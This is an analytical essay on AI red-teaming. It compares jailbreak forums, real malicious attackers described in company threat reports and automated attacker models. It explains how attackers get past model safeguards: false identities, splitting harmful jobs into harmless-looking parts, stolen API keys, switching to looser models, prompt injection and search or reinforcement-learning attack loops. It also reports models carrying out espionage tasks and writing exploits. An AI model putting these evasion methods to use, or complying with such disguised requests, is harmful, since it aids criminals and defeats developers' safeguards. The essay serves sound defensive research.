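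Members also get feedback quickly. A chatbot's reply shows within seconds whether an attempt has worked, and commenters on forum posts often discuss whether a prompt still works. Feedback can be effective even without a motivated person. Yu and colleagues built a program that repeatedly revised 766 of their participants' failed prompts and checked the replies, and it got 729 of them to work within 100 rounds. Some of the participants who gave up may have been closer to success than they realised.

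Forum members also keep working on jailbreaks after a product's release, when many red team engagements have ended. This can continue without much devotion from most members because new people replace those who lose interest. Shen and colleagues identified 803 accounts that had shared a jailbreak, and 79% of them had done so only once. Only 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most active posted 36 over 250 days and moved on to newer models as they appeared. Enjoyment probably explains much of that effort, since few people would do it for eight months without pay if they disliked it.

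A company can give its testers some of these advantages by having them read the forums, share their failures, vary one another's attacks and keep testing after launch. But it can't easily give them access to attacks that people keep private. One group of prompts that began on Discord took 109 days to reach prompt-sharing websites and 142 to reach Reddit, apparently because members asked one another not to spread them where developers might notice.

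### Against the models of 2025 and 2026

The success rates from 2023 are a poor guide to how well attacks work on the best-defended models today. A role-playing prompt that persuades such a model to answer may still fail to get past its filters. In 2023 a person could copy a prompt from a website and get answers to almost any forbidden question. In Anthropic's public demo two years later, hundreds of people produced only one clear universal jailbreak in a week.

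But defences vary a lot between developers, and FAR.AI's testers still jailbroke some 2026 models cheaply. Competitors in the Gray Swan contest also reused templates, much as forum members had. The old studies are probably still a reasonable guide to how jailbreaks spread and change, even though their prompts are obsolete.

New models also still attract attackers immediately. On June 12, three days after Claude Fable 5 went on sale, *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (Europa Press, 2026) reported that a cybersecurity researcher had got past the model's filters in less than 48 hours and extracted cyberattack manuals and chemical processes. The invited testers found no universal jailbreak before launch, but the two reports may both be right, because a narrower method could produce dangerous-looking answers on two subjects.

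In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, claimed to have found a universal jailbreak but withheld it. Outsiders can't judge how many requests it works on, or how accurate the answers are, without seeing it. Withholding it keeps it away from criminals who copy public jailbreaks. But other hobbyists can't test or improve it, and developers can't repair the flaw unless Pliny shows it to them or they find it themselves.

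## What do attackers with harmful aims actually do?

People who mean harm have good reason to keep their methods secret, unlike hobbyists, who post their jailbreaks for others to use. Most of what the public knows about their methods comes from the companies whose models they use. These companies can read much of the traffic, ban accounts, and publish the cases they consider most important.

Most of the attackers in these reports use the model as a tool to break into a company, run a scam or track a dissident, and have little interest in the model itself. A safeguard matters to them only when it gets in the way. They can then look for a new jailbreak, but they can also copy an old one, lie about who they are, split the job into harmless-looking pieces, use somebody else's account, or switch to a less guarded model.

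### Familiar break-ins, done faster

*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (Markovic, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers. The group found that attackers still relied on stolen passwords and unpatched systems but worked through them much faster. Several used free programs written for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, so tools built for assigned adversaries are evidently useful to malicious ones too. The FBI warned on November 13 that attackers had been using one of these programs, ARTEX, against banks, hospitals, energy companies and others since at least August.

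Google also found a server where an attacker was running a program called exploit_agent. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, identifies the flaw the update repaired, then writes an attack and launches it without human help. Attackers have long exploited owners who are slow to install updates, but the automation is new.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It similarly describes attackers using stolen credentials, phishing and exposed services, and reports that none of the cyber operations depended on an entirely novel technique. Some attackers did find new flaws, but of familiar kinds. One political hacker used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress and got into at least four sites. A Chinese-speaking group set AI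 agents to search network equipment for flaws, and the agents produced more than a dozen possible ones in a month.

### How often attackers use each tactic

The reports describe how attackers got into their victims' systems in more detail than how they got past the model's safeguards. The closest thing to a count is Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), was writing malware and other offensive tools, which 67.3% of the accounts did. But this figure doesn't show how the users got the model to help.

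Google reported in January 2025 that attackers trying to get past Gemini's safeguards mostly used basic methods or copied public jailbreaks, sometimes with small changes, and that these attempts failed. Later reports cover the other tactics in more detail. Because they consist of selected cases, they can show which tactics recur but not what share of attackers use each one.

| Tactic | How it appears in the reports |
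|---|---|
| False identity or purpose | Recurs in Google's and Anthropic's reports, among both state-backed groups and criminals |
| Stolen, pooled or resold accounts | Recurs; three of the six groups in Anthropic's section on cyber operations ran attacks on stolen access |
| Splitting up the work | Recurs in Anthropic's malware and weapons cases |
| Switching models | Several cases, including a service that did it automatically |
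| Copying a public jailbreak | The usual approach in Google's January 2025 report |
| Inventing a new jailbreak | Few clear cases, the largest by AI companies trying to copy Claude |

### Real attackers who posed as testers

The best-known case of a false identity is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

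The operators chose the targets and built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They told Claude it worked for a legitimate security firm and was carrying out defensive tests. They broke the operation into small technical tasks, so that Claude saw each one without the purpose behind it. Claude mapped the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that humans stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

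So the malicious attackers pretended to be people assigned to attack. The pretence was plausible because penetration testers make the same requests for good reasons. It also took little ingenuity, since novices had thought of much the same thing when they told GPT-3.5 that a fake news story would protect people.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a hacker who asked Gemini for help with a compromised system and was refused. The hacker then claimed to be in a hacking contest, got useful answers, and kept using the excuse. Others posed as students or researchers, according to Google (2025). In May 2026, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that another group of attackers, looking for flaws in internet routers, had told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor.

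Some attackers don't have to pretend very hard because they have experience of legitimate security work or learn from it. Anthropic identified two members of the Chinese-speaking group as undergraduates. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another. A member of a data theft and extortion ring claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that this attacker had also broken into and extorted. The same attacker seems to have read other people's bounty reports to prepare for attacks. Google found hackers feeding a model more than 85,000 old cases from a Chinese bug bounty platform to make it better at finding flaws.

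If the extortionist's claim is true, the same person was both a bounty hunter, paid by result, and a malicious attacker against the same companies. That would make any gap between bounty hunters and criminals more likely to come from their incentives than from how they think.

### Other people's accounts

A developer can ban an account that keeps asking for malware, so attackers work hard to get more accounts. Many steal API keys, which are codes that let a program use a customer's paid access to a model. Companies often accidentally expose these keys in published code or apps.

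The political hacker in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign against European parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. A program switched between the keys so that the hacker's traffic blended in with the owners'. Members of the extortion ring used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic notes that a stolen key gives a criminal something to sell, free computing, and cover, since the activity appears to come from the key's owner.

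One Russian-speaking criminal used prompt injection to get credentials from an AI company, by feeding hidden instructions to its automated system for evaluating software. The attacker then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, making only small changes for each. This reuse resembles the templates in the Gray Swan contest, though the attacker's reward was access to real systems.

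Other attackers buy access or register accounts in bulk. Google found hackers using free software to register premium accounts automatically and to pool accounts from several developers. In September 2026, Google again reported attackers stealing access to paid AI services (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). An underground service called Xanthorox claimed to have its own model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones (Hultquist, 2026, *Cloud CISO Perspectives*).

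In December 2024, Microsoft sued members of one such business, a group it calls Storm-2139. Two months later it named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, the group collected customers' login details from public sources and used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's own. It then altered what the services would do and resold access, with instructions for making forbidden images such as sexual pictures of celebrities. Microsoft distinguished between people who built the tools, people who adapted and supplied them, and people who used them to make images.

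Because of this division of labour, the average customer's skill is a poor guide to the danger. Only the builders had to know how to get past the safeguards, much as one person on a jailbreaking forum can supply jailbreaks to thousands. A red team that imitates a typical customer typing into a chat window would miss most of the danger, because the customer has already bought a way around the safeguards.

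Bans also matter less to an attacker with fifty spare accounts, so a developer can't dismiss a jailbreak just because using it would soon get an account banned.

### Smaller pieces and weaker models

Splitting up a job takes more planning than claiming a false identity, but it can work without a jailbreak. Anthropic describes an Iranian attacker who used Claude to develop malware and fake login pages to target people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Its safeguards were less consistent when the attacker divided the work into ordinary-looking programming tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions.

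Attackers can succeed more often by dividing a harmful job into harmless-looking parts than by asking for it openly. Suppose a model agrees to one openly malicious request in ten, but accepts each of eight harmless-looking parts of the same job 95% of the time. If the decisions are independent, the attacker gets all eight parts about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). The attacker then needs some skill to fit the parts together, but none of the eight replies would look like a failure in a test that scored them one at a time.

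A group in Yemen that was writing guidance software for rockets also hid the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed it. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and came back within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong.

OpenAI's October 2025 misuse report describes a similar pattern. When OpenAI's models refused direct requests for malware, some users asked instead for pieces of code that were each harmless on their own. OpenAI concluded that attackers were using AI to speed up methods they already had, and were not getting new offensive abilities from its models.

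Sometimes attackers don't need to split a harmful task into parts, because no single request looks bad. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 characters on a network of dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-playing app, and Claude stayed in character in practically every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The fraud was in what the apps told their customers and how they charged them, which a reviewer couldn't see from one conversation.

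An attacker who keeps getting refusals can also switch to another model. Anthropic found a platform that gave biologists in countries it doesn't serve covert access to several models. The developer had set it up to send sensitive biology questions to models with looser safeguards, and wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. Some of the platform's users were working on a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity. Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists meant harm, and they may not have, but someone who did could use the same kind of service.

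In another case, filters on Anthropic's stronger models restricted a bird flu researcher to two of its weakest. Anthropic considers this a partial success because the weaker models could give only limited help. That view is reasonable, but it depends on what else the person can use. A red team usually tests one model, so it may report that an attacker can't get an answer from that model when a real attacker would have switched to another after the second refusal.

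### When attackers do look for something new

The largest search for a jailbreak in Anthropic's report came from a competitor, one of several Chinese AI companies that wanted to train their own models on the written reasoning Claude produces before it answers. The company sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but some worked, and the company used those in a larger campaign.

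This resembles the automated search in Nasr and colleagues' experiments, so real attackers do sometimes make the kind of effort that researchers imagine. Google (2026) similarly reported in February that it had seen no direct attacks on leading models by advanced state-backed hackers, but had seen frequent attempts by private companies to extract a model's abilities.

The difference may be due to the alternatives each attacker has. Someone who wants help with malware can lie, split up the task or use another model. A company that wants Claude's reasoning has to get it from Claude, and may earn a lot if it succeeds. If so, malicious attackers are inventive when they have a lot to gain and easier methods fail. This explanation fits the reports fairly well, but they contain too few cases to test it.

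Criminals can also exploit AI refusals. Calcalist's *Cybercriminals are turning AI’s safety guardrails against it* describes a group that put material about biological and nuclear weapons into the comments of its malware so that AI security scanners would refuse to examine the code. A red team that counts every refusal as a success for the defense wouldn't think to look for this, because the attacker wants the refusal.

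### The attackers that researchers imagine

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* that academic research was preparing for the wrong kind of attacker. A gradient shows how a model's output would change with each small change to its input. An attacker who can calculate it can find the most effective changes, and many published attacks work this way. The researchers argued that real attackers use much simpler tactics, and that this is why companies hadn't prioritised defences against gradient-based attacks.

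One of their case studies concerned phishing, in which criminals copy a website, such as a bank's, to collect passwords. The researchers looked at phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector, which used machine learning to judge pages by their appearance. The criminals had used tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, which take almost no effort and require no knowledge of the model.

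Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that researchers should consider what resources an attack takes and whether one that takes fewer would do. The evidence since then mostly supports them. Microsoft's red team found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematical ones, and the Instagram hijackers simply asked for what they wanted. But a phishing page that fooled the detector completely and went unreported probably wouldn't have been in the sample Apruzzese and colleagues studied. Every company threat report has the same problem with attacks that go unnoticed.

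### Are attackers simple, or are these the ones who got caught?

Red teams may overestimate real attackers, since testers spend weeks looking for universal jailbreaks while criminals steal API keys and pose as security consultants. If so, developers should shift some testing towards stolen accounts, divided tasks and false identities.

Alternatively, companies may mainly see the careless attackers. Suppose 900 careless people and 100 inventive ones misuse a model. If the developer catches half of the careless ones and 5% of the inventive ones, it bans 450 careless people and five inventive ones. Inventive people then make up only about 1% of the people in its records, although they are 10% of those misusing the model.

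There is good reason to think something like this happens. Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, which work best on behaviour that somebody already knows to look for. It says open malice often indicates an unsophisticated user, because more capable ones hide their purpose. Anthropic also can't see some of the traffic. The biology platform used a service that kept no record of its conversations, and a surveillance system that a consultant built with Claude's help for Mali's intelligence agency runs on local models that Anthropic can't switch off.

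Evidence from victims offers a partial check, because it doesn't depend on a developer noticing a suspicious prompt. Google's reports draw on investigations of break-ins as well as on Gemini's traffic, and the investigations also mostly show old methods. In one case in May 2026, Google found that criminals had probably used AI to discover an unknown way around the second login step in a popular administration tool. Google doesn't think they used Gemini, so it learned of this from the attack code rather than its own logs. But victims' evidence is biased toward attackers who are easy to catch. The operator of exploit_agent had left the server exposed, and Google says that current attack programs give up stealth for speed. A break-in also can't show how the attacker persuaded a model to help.

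However, Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel misuse it had found, not typical examples. If even these attackers mostly lied, stole access and split up their work, the ordinary ones it caught were probably even less inventive.

The first reading is therefore right about the attackers we know of, and they are numerous enough to deserve more of a red team's time. But a developer also has reason to search for difficult jailbreaks, because a single person who gets real help with a biological weapon could do more damage than a thousand simple frauds. This is true even if no report has ever described the methods such a person would use.

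The companies are also reporting on their own products. A ban makes a developer look vigilant, a finding that attackers gained little is reassuring, and a finding that they gained a lot makes the model look capable. Anthropic uses its report to argue for restricting advanced biology features to approved users, and its complaints about copying concern direct competitors. Outsiders can't inspect the conversations. Some security researchers criticised the November 2025 account for omitting technical details, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would have let others check it. The September 2026 report includes many such details.

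A company's admissions of failure are probably more reliable than its reports of success, since it has little reason to invent failures. In one case, a user linked to a Chinese police academy asked Claude for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, and Claude refused. The user then rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control.

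## Can an AI model stand in for the attacker?

Some malicious attackers already leave the work to an AI model, as the operator of exploit_agent did. A developer that tests its system with an attacking model is copying those attackers fairly closely. But the model has no use for stolen money or a weapon, so its results also help show how much of an attacker's work depends on having a motive.

### Persona, search and reward

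The simplest method is to give a model a persona and a goal. Feffer and colleagues found that such instructions often also tell the model it has no ethical limits. These instructions weren't enough in their own experiment, where the attacking model's first attempts failed and a program had to keep revising them based on the target's replies.

Evolutionary search builds on this kind of revision. A program prompts the model for many variations on an attack, keeps the best and prompts it for variations on those. Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself, making it more likely to write the kind of attack that scored well.

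Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as versions of one loop. Suppose a developer wants to know whether anyone can get a support assistant to reveal a customer's address. One round might go like this.

1. Propose: the attacking model writes several new messages.
2. Score: a program sends each message to the assistant, and a second model grades the reply from 1 to 10. A flat refusal gets 1, and a reply that reveals part of the address might get 6.
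3. Select: the program picks out the messages with the highest scores.
4. Update: in evolutionary search, these messages become the starting point for the next round. In reinforcement learning, the scores are used to retrain the attacking model.

Nasr and colleagues did the retraining with GRPO, a method that compares each message's score with the average for its group. If four messages score 1, 1, 2 and 8, the average is 3, so they receive −2, −2, −1 and +5, before an adjustment for how widely the scores vary. Training then makes messages like the fourth more likely and messages like the other three less likely.

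Reward guides the model's attempts partly as desire guides a person's. A fraudster who wants an account remembers what nearly worked and tries something similar, and retraining has much the same effect on the model's next attempt. But if all four messages score 1, each score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the round. A determined person might keep thinking of new approaches after a hundred identical refusals.

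The reward also limits what an attacking model looks for, as much as a brief limits a tester. A model rewarded for drawing offensive replies from Meta's assistant would have had no incentive to ask for access to someone else's account.

The method can be very effective with a suitable reward. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of the harmful requests they tested against a defence that adds protective text to the model's prompt, and on all of them against a defence that trains the model to resist known attacks. Their evolutionary search got past another defence in 76% of test scenarios without being given its design, and in 95% when given the design.

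The attacking model can also be much smaller than its target. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that now covers research from 2025 and 2026, describes attackers with only a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that learned by reinforcement to jailbreak far larger models.

### What a persona adds

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether personas improve RainbowPlus, an existing search program that rewrites harmful requests by combining a type of harm with a style of attack, such as misspelling. The researchers added instructions to write as a particular person. Two of the personas were "red-teaming experts" (a political strategist and a historical revisionist), and two were ordinary users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor). In other conditions, a model invented a persona to suit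 each request.

GPT-4o wrote the attacks, was their target and judged the results, with 2,000 attempts in each condition. In a second *PersonaTeaming* paper, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on six target models. The table gives success as a share of attempts. Variety runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the attacks have fewer words in common.

| Persona | Success on GPT-4o, 2025 | Average success on six models, 2026 | Variety, 2026 |
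|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 15% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 21% | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 26% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 14% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 13% | 0.63 |
| Invented experts | 23% | 22% | 0.63 |
| Invented ordinary users | 15% | 16% | 0.67 |

Personas can therefore raise success considerably, but the effect depends on which persona is used. In the larger study, the two fixed personas of ordinary users did slightly worse than no persona. Inventing a new expert persona for each request was the only method that clearly improved both success and variety.

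The 2026 paper suggests that explicit motives make attacks more successful, while details of everyday life make them more varied. However, the expert personas had both motives and relevant skills that the ordinary users lacked, so the skills may explain their greater success. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to remove only the motive from an expert persona and rerun the test.

The success of the best persona, the historical revisionist, also has a simpler possible explanation. It moved requests into the past, and historical scenarios were already among RainbowPlus's attack styles, so it may have helped mainly by making the program more often use a tactic that worked on these models. The 2025 paper also warns that its personas can be stereotyped and that the method isn't designed to reproduce how real people with those backgrounds would act.

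### Scripts and people on the same challenges

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared automated and manual attacks by users of Crucible, a free site where people practise attacking AI systems. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges, many of which involved extracting a secret from a chatbot.

The researchers counted each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of cases where they used any automation and 47.6% of cases where they worked entirely by hand. Among the cases with automation, the rate was 76.9% when users relied on it alone and 63.1% when they also worked by hand.

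These figures don't show that AI attackers beat human ones. "Automated" meant that a person seemed to be running a program, and that program might only work through a list of variations. People who can write such programs may also be better at attacking chatbots. Users also chose when to automate, so the two groups differed in the challenges they faced as well as their methods.

The gap is even harder to interpret because the researchers inferred automation from users' behaviour. They began by labelling sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions of ten or fewer as manual. Somebody who gave up after five tries would therefore start out in the manual group. So would somebody who succeeded on the fifth try, which would narrow the gap, but part of the gap may still reflect users' persistence rather than automation.

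Persistence is probably the clearest advantage of automation. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. In one automated session, the user's program failed 613 times before it got a chatbot to reveal a hidden database table. Mulla and colleagues think a person working by hand would have given up on that approach after dozens of failures. A program can be instructed to continue, so it doesn't depend on the strong motive that might keep a person going.

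Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones, partly because people have little reason to write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in a minute or two.

### Models that plan a conversation

In the Crucible study, people still decided what to try. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, left more of that choice to the attacking models. Four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, each received one set of instructions. Each then tried to get nine target models to help with 70 harmful requests, in conversations of ten turns.

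In Hagendorff and colleagues' 2025 preprint, three AI judges scored the replies from 0 to 5. Only a 5, meant for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

The study's headline success rate is 97.14%, meaning that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer with the top score of 5. Other ways of counting give much lower figures. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer to only two of the 70 requests across all four attackers. Targets gave such answers most often on cybercrime, where only 7.89% of their replies scored a 5.

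Two comparisons suggest that the attackers' planning mattered. When the researchers put the requests directly to the targets, even the most compliant model gave top-scoring answers to only about 4% of them. When they used DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, as the attacker on a sample of requests, only four of 900 replies scored a 5, a much lower rate than the reasoning models achieved. They tried only one non-reasoning attacker, however.

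All three models had been told to attack, but they also differed in when they stopped. DeepSeek-R1 often identified the target's answer as harmful and refused to continue, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and ask nothing more. Both behaved more like hobbyists who are satisfied once the target complies. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for further detail and practical applications, more like a malicious attacker who has to use the answer.

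Qwen3 235B was a poor attacker, achieving a top score on only 13% of the requests. It often explained its strategy to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

### A tournament against improving defences

Most of these experiments used targets that stayed the same. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacking system whose opponents were also improving. A team from NOVA University of Lisbon built it for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, where it tried to get coding assistants to write malicious code or explain how to carry out cyberattacks.

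The system had several types of attack and a planner that decided which to use. For each type, the planner added a bonus to its success rate so far:

success rate + 2 × √(ln *n* / *nᵢ*)

Here *n* is the total number of attacks so far, and *nᵢ* is the number of that type. Suppose the system has made 200 attacks. A type that has worked in 80% of 100 attempts scores 0.80 plus a bonus of 0.46, or 1.26. One that has worked in 60% of ten attempts scores 0.60 plus a bonus of 1.46, or 2.06, so the planner tries the second type next. The bonus shrinks as the planner uses a type more. Like curiosity in a person, it leads the system to try types of attack it has rarely used.

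In practice runs against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65.5% of this planner's attacks succeeded, compared with 29% when each attack type was used equally often. The gain was much smaller on two weaker targets, where equal use already succeeded about 80% of the time and the choice of attack therefore mattered less.

The team also used reinforcement learning to steer one of its attacks, with more modest results. The best version, which penalised openly harmful messages early in a conversation, raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 37.75% to 43.75%. Nasr and colleagues got much higher success rates with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because they trained their attacker directly against each defence, whereas Horal and colleagues trained theirs on other models.

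RedTWIZ's overall success rate was 27.83% in the first tournament, before it had a planner. In the second, with a planner and more types of attack, the rate rose to 34.93%, the second-highest of any team. In the third it fell to 12.29%, although the team had refined its attacks and added a second planner to choose the type of malicious code. Horal and colleagues say the defenders had become more resilient, and that attackers have to keep innovating as defenders adapt. The planners could choose only among the methods and subjects the team gave them, so much of that innovation still had to come from people.

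### Refusals, repetition and fallible graders

A model may refuse to play the attacker. Feffer and colleagues turned off their attacking model's reasoning because it refused when reasoning was on. Yet the experiment with DeepSeek-V3 suggests that reasoning makes a model a much better attacker. So the most capable attacking models may also be among the hardest to use, at least for anyone who can't change how the model was trained.

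People can be reluctant too. In the 2026 *PersonaTeaming* paper, Deng and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to write personas for an attacking model. Ten based at least one persona on themselves, but participants were less willing to pursue harmful content in the first person. One explained, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." Writing about an invented character made it easier to continue, so human testers may also find it easier to attack as somebody else.

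Attacking models also tend to repeat known tactics. The reasoning models mostly used methods suggested in their instructions, such as flattery and claims of an educational purpose, and Hagendorff and colleagues saw little additional creativity. Search programs can also keep repeating one type of attack. In one of Horal and colleagues' practice runs, 147 of a simpler planner's 200 attacks were of a single type. Its success rate was 85%, compared with 84% for the planner they chose, which spread its attacks much more evenly. A developer comparing only the success rates would miss this difference in coverage.

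People often supply the starting ideas. Amazon (2025) describes a program for testing its Nova models that starts with prompts human evaluators have identified as likely to cause trouble. A model writes more prompts like them, and the successful ones become examples for the next round. This is an efficient way to build on what people have found, but it may be slow to find flaws that only very different prompts would expose.

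The grader is another weak point. A program that searches for high scores can find attacks that fool the grader without producing anything harmful. Nasr and colleagues saw this happen and checked their successful attacks by hand. Horal and colleagues tested one grader that caught nearly 99% of malicious code, but only 62.5% of the code it flagged was malicious. They chose a stricter grader for the tournament because false alarms would have led the planner to favour attacks that didn't work.

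Despite these problems, models can already try more variations than most people, faster and with more patience. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues' search program outdid two of three individual competitors, though not the crowd, and attacking models have improved since. In 2026 Feffer and colleagues replaced their small attacking model with a leading commercial one, and success rates rose across the same targets. OpenAI also found new jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra through searches that used a great deal of computing.

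People and models may do best together, though the evidence is thin. All 11 practitioners were surprised by prompts that the model wrote from their own personas, and said they wouldn't have thought of those directions. But they used the persona tool last and for about 30 minutes, after ten minutes of working by hand and ten with another tool, so practice and extra time could explain part of any improvement.

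None of these experiments set a model and a group of criminals against the same system. They show that models can find many working attacks, but not how many of those attacks criminals would use.

### Does a model argue better for what it "believes"?

If sincerity improves an argument, a model trained to avoid harm might be a weaker attacker even when it accepts the role. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied a related question in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked four models 300 questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and counted a model as believing an answer if it kept giving that answer when they repeated and reworded the question. They dropped any question that a model answered inconsistently, which left 145.

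The models then debated one another, arguing both sides of each question, while a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner. All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the view they had stated beforehand. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the other side more.

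Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as lying can in people. A simpler possibility is that the debaters and the judge mostly shared the same views. A model arguing for its own view would then usually also be arguing for the judge's, and could win more often even with worse arguments. The judge tended to choose the same side of a question whichever model argued for it, with about 85% agreement in the debates where both models argued at the same time. The researchers acknowledge that the judge's own views probably played a substantial role, and they used no human judges.

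Even if the effect is real, it wouldn't mean that a model has to want harm to attack well. Giving the same answer repeatedly is only weak evidence of what a model believes, and it doesn't measure what the model wants. A jailbreak also works if the target produces the forbidden answer for any reason, whether or not the attacker has won a moral argument. Human debaters did only very slightly better when they drew the side their beliefs favoured, and the models wrote strong arguments for views they had rejected. When told that the judge held the opposite view, the models often chose to defend the judge's side instead of their own. An attacking model that can adapt to its target in this way may be almost as effective when arguing for something it would otherwise reject, provided it doesn't refuse the task.

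## How can assigned testers be made more like real attackers?

An employer can change most of the conditions that usually separate testers from real attackers, such as how much time they have, which systems they may target and who judges the result, but it can't make a salaried tester want stolen money. European banks have been adjusting these conditions for longer than AI developers have.

### Copying known attackers

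In May 2018, the ECB, the euro area's central bank, published TIBER-EU, a testing scheme it had developed with the EU's national central banks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) now requires significant banks to undergo such tests at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

The tests are threat-led, meaning that testers copy attackers who might really target the bank. An outside firm first spends about four weeks studying the bank and its likely attackers. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) requires the firm to profile these attackers, as specific groups or general types, and describe their goals and methods. The bank then chooses at least three scenarios, which together must threaten the availability of a service and the integrity and confidentiality of data. One scenario may depart from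 known threats so that testers can try methods nobody has seen yet.

The testers then attack the bank's live systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the detailed DORA rules, calls for these attacks to last at least 12 weeks. Only a few people at the bank know about the test. The staff who defend its systems aren't told, because knowing would make them more alert than usual. If the testers get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. Afterwards, the testers and defenders review the attack together.

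All of this gives testers a real attacker's goals and methods, and more time than most red teams get, though it doesn't change their own motives. The ECB acknowledges that real attackers may also prepare for months and ignore the legal and ethical limits that testers respect. The leg-ups help with this problem. For example, if the law stops a tester from buying a stolen password, the bank can supply a working one.

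AI developers could fairly cheaply keep some tests secret from the staff who look for misuse. Some of a developer's hired testers could open ordinary accounts, which it can ban. They could act out scenarios from the developer's own records of misuse, such as using stolen accounts or splitting a job into harmless-looking parts.

This approach can only copy attackers someone has noticed. If developers mostly catch careless people, most of the scenarios will feature careless attackers too, and making one scenario in three unusual only partly fixes this. The Commission bases its rules largely on regulators' experience with earlier tests, but regulators can't tell from that experience how many break-ins the tests prevented.

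Attacking live systems is also risky, because testers may crash them or expose customers' data. The ECB treats three years as the normal interval between tests because of the cost. Testers who attack for twelve weeks every three years are active about 8% of the time.

### Protecting people who test uninvited

Outsiders who test a model without an invitation may lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that the leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited much of this work, including jailbreaking. It also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator plagiarised existing work.

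Criminals ignore the terms of service that honest researchers follow, so researchers may avoid the flaws that criminals exploit. Longpre and colleagues also saw an incentive for researchers to study milder problems, such as attacks that produce text rather than more provocative images. The threat of punishment therefore makes even curious or determined volunteers less like real attackers.

The researchers proposed that companies make two promises. In a legal safe harbour, the company agrees not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules, for example by reporting flaws promptly and leaving other people's data alone, and it can't be the only judge of good faith. In a technical safe harbour, the company agrees not to penalise these testers' accounts. This is harder because a researcher's requests can look like an abuser's. Universities or non-profit organisations could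 approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

The evidence on how fear affects testers comes from informal discussions among researchers and leaves out people the rules had put off entirely. It is good evidence that fear changes what some testers do, but it doesn't show how many more flaws they would find if they were protected. The legal promise seems feasible, since OpenAI extended its own to cover research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal.

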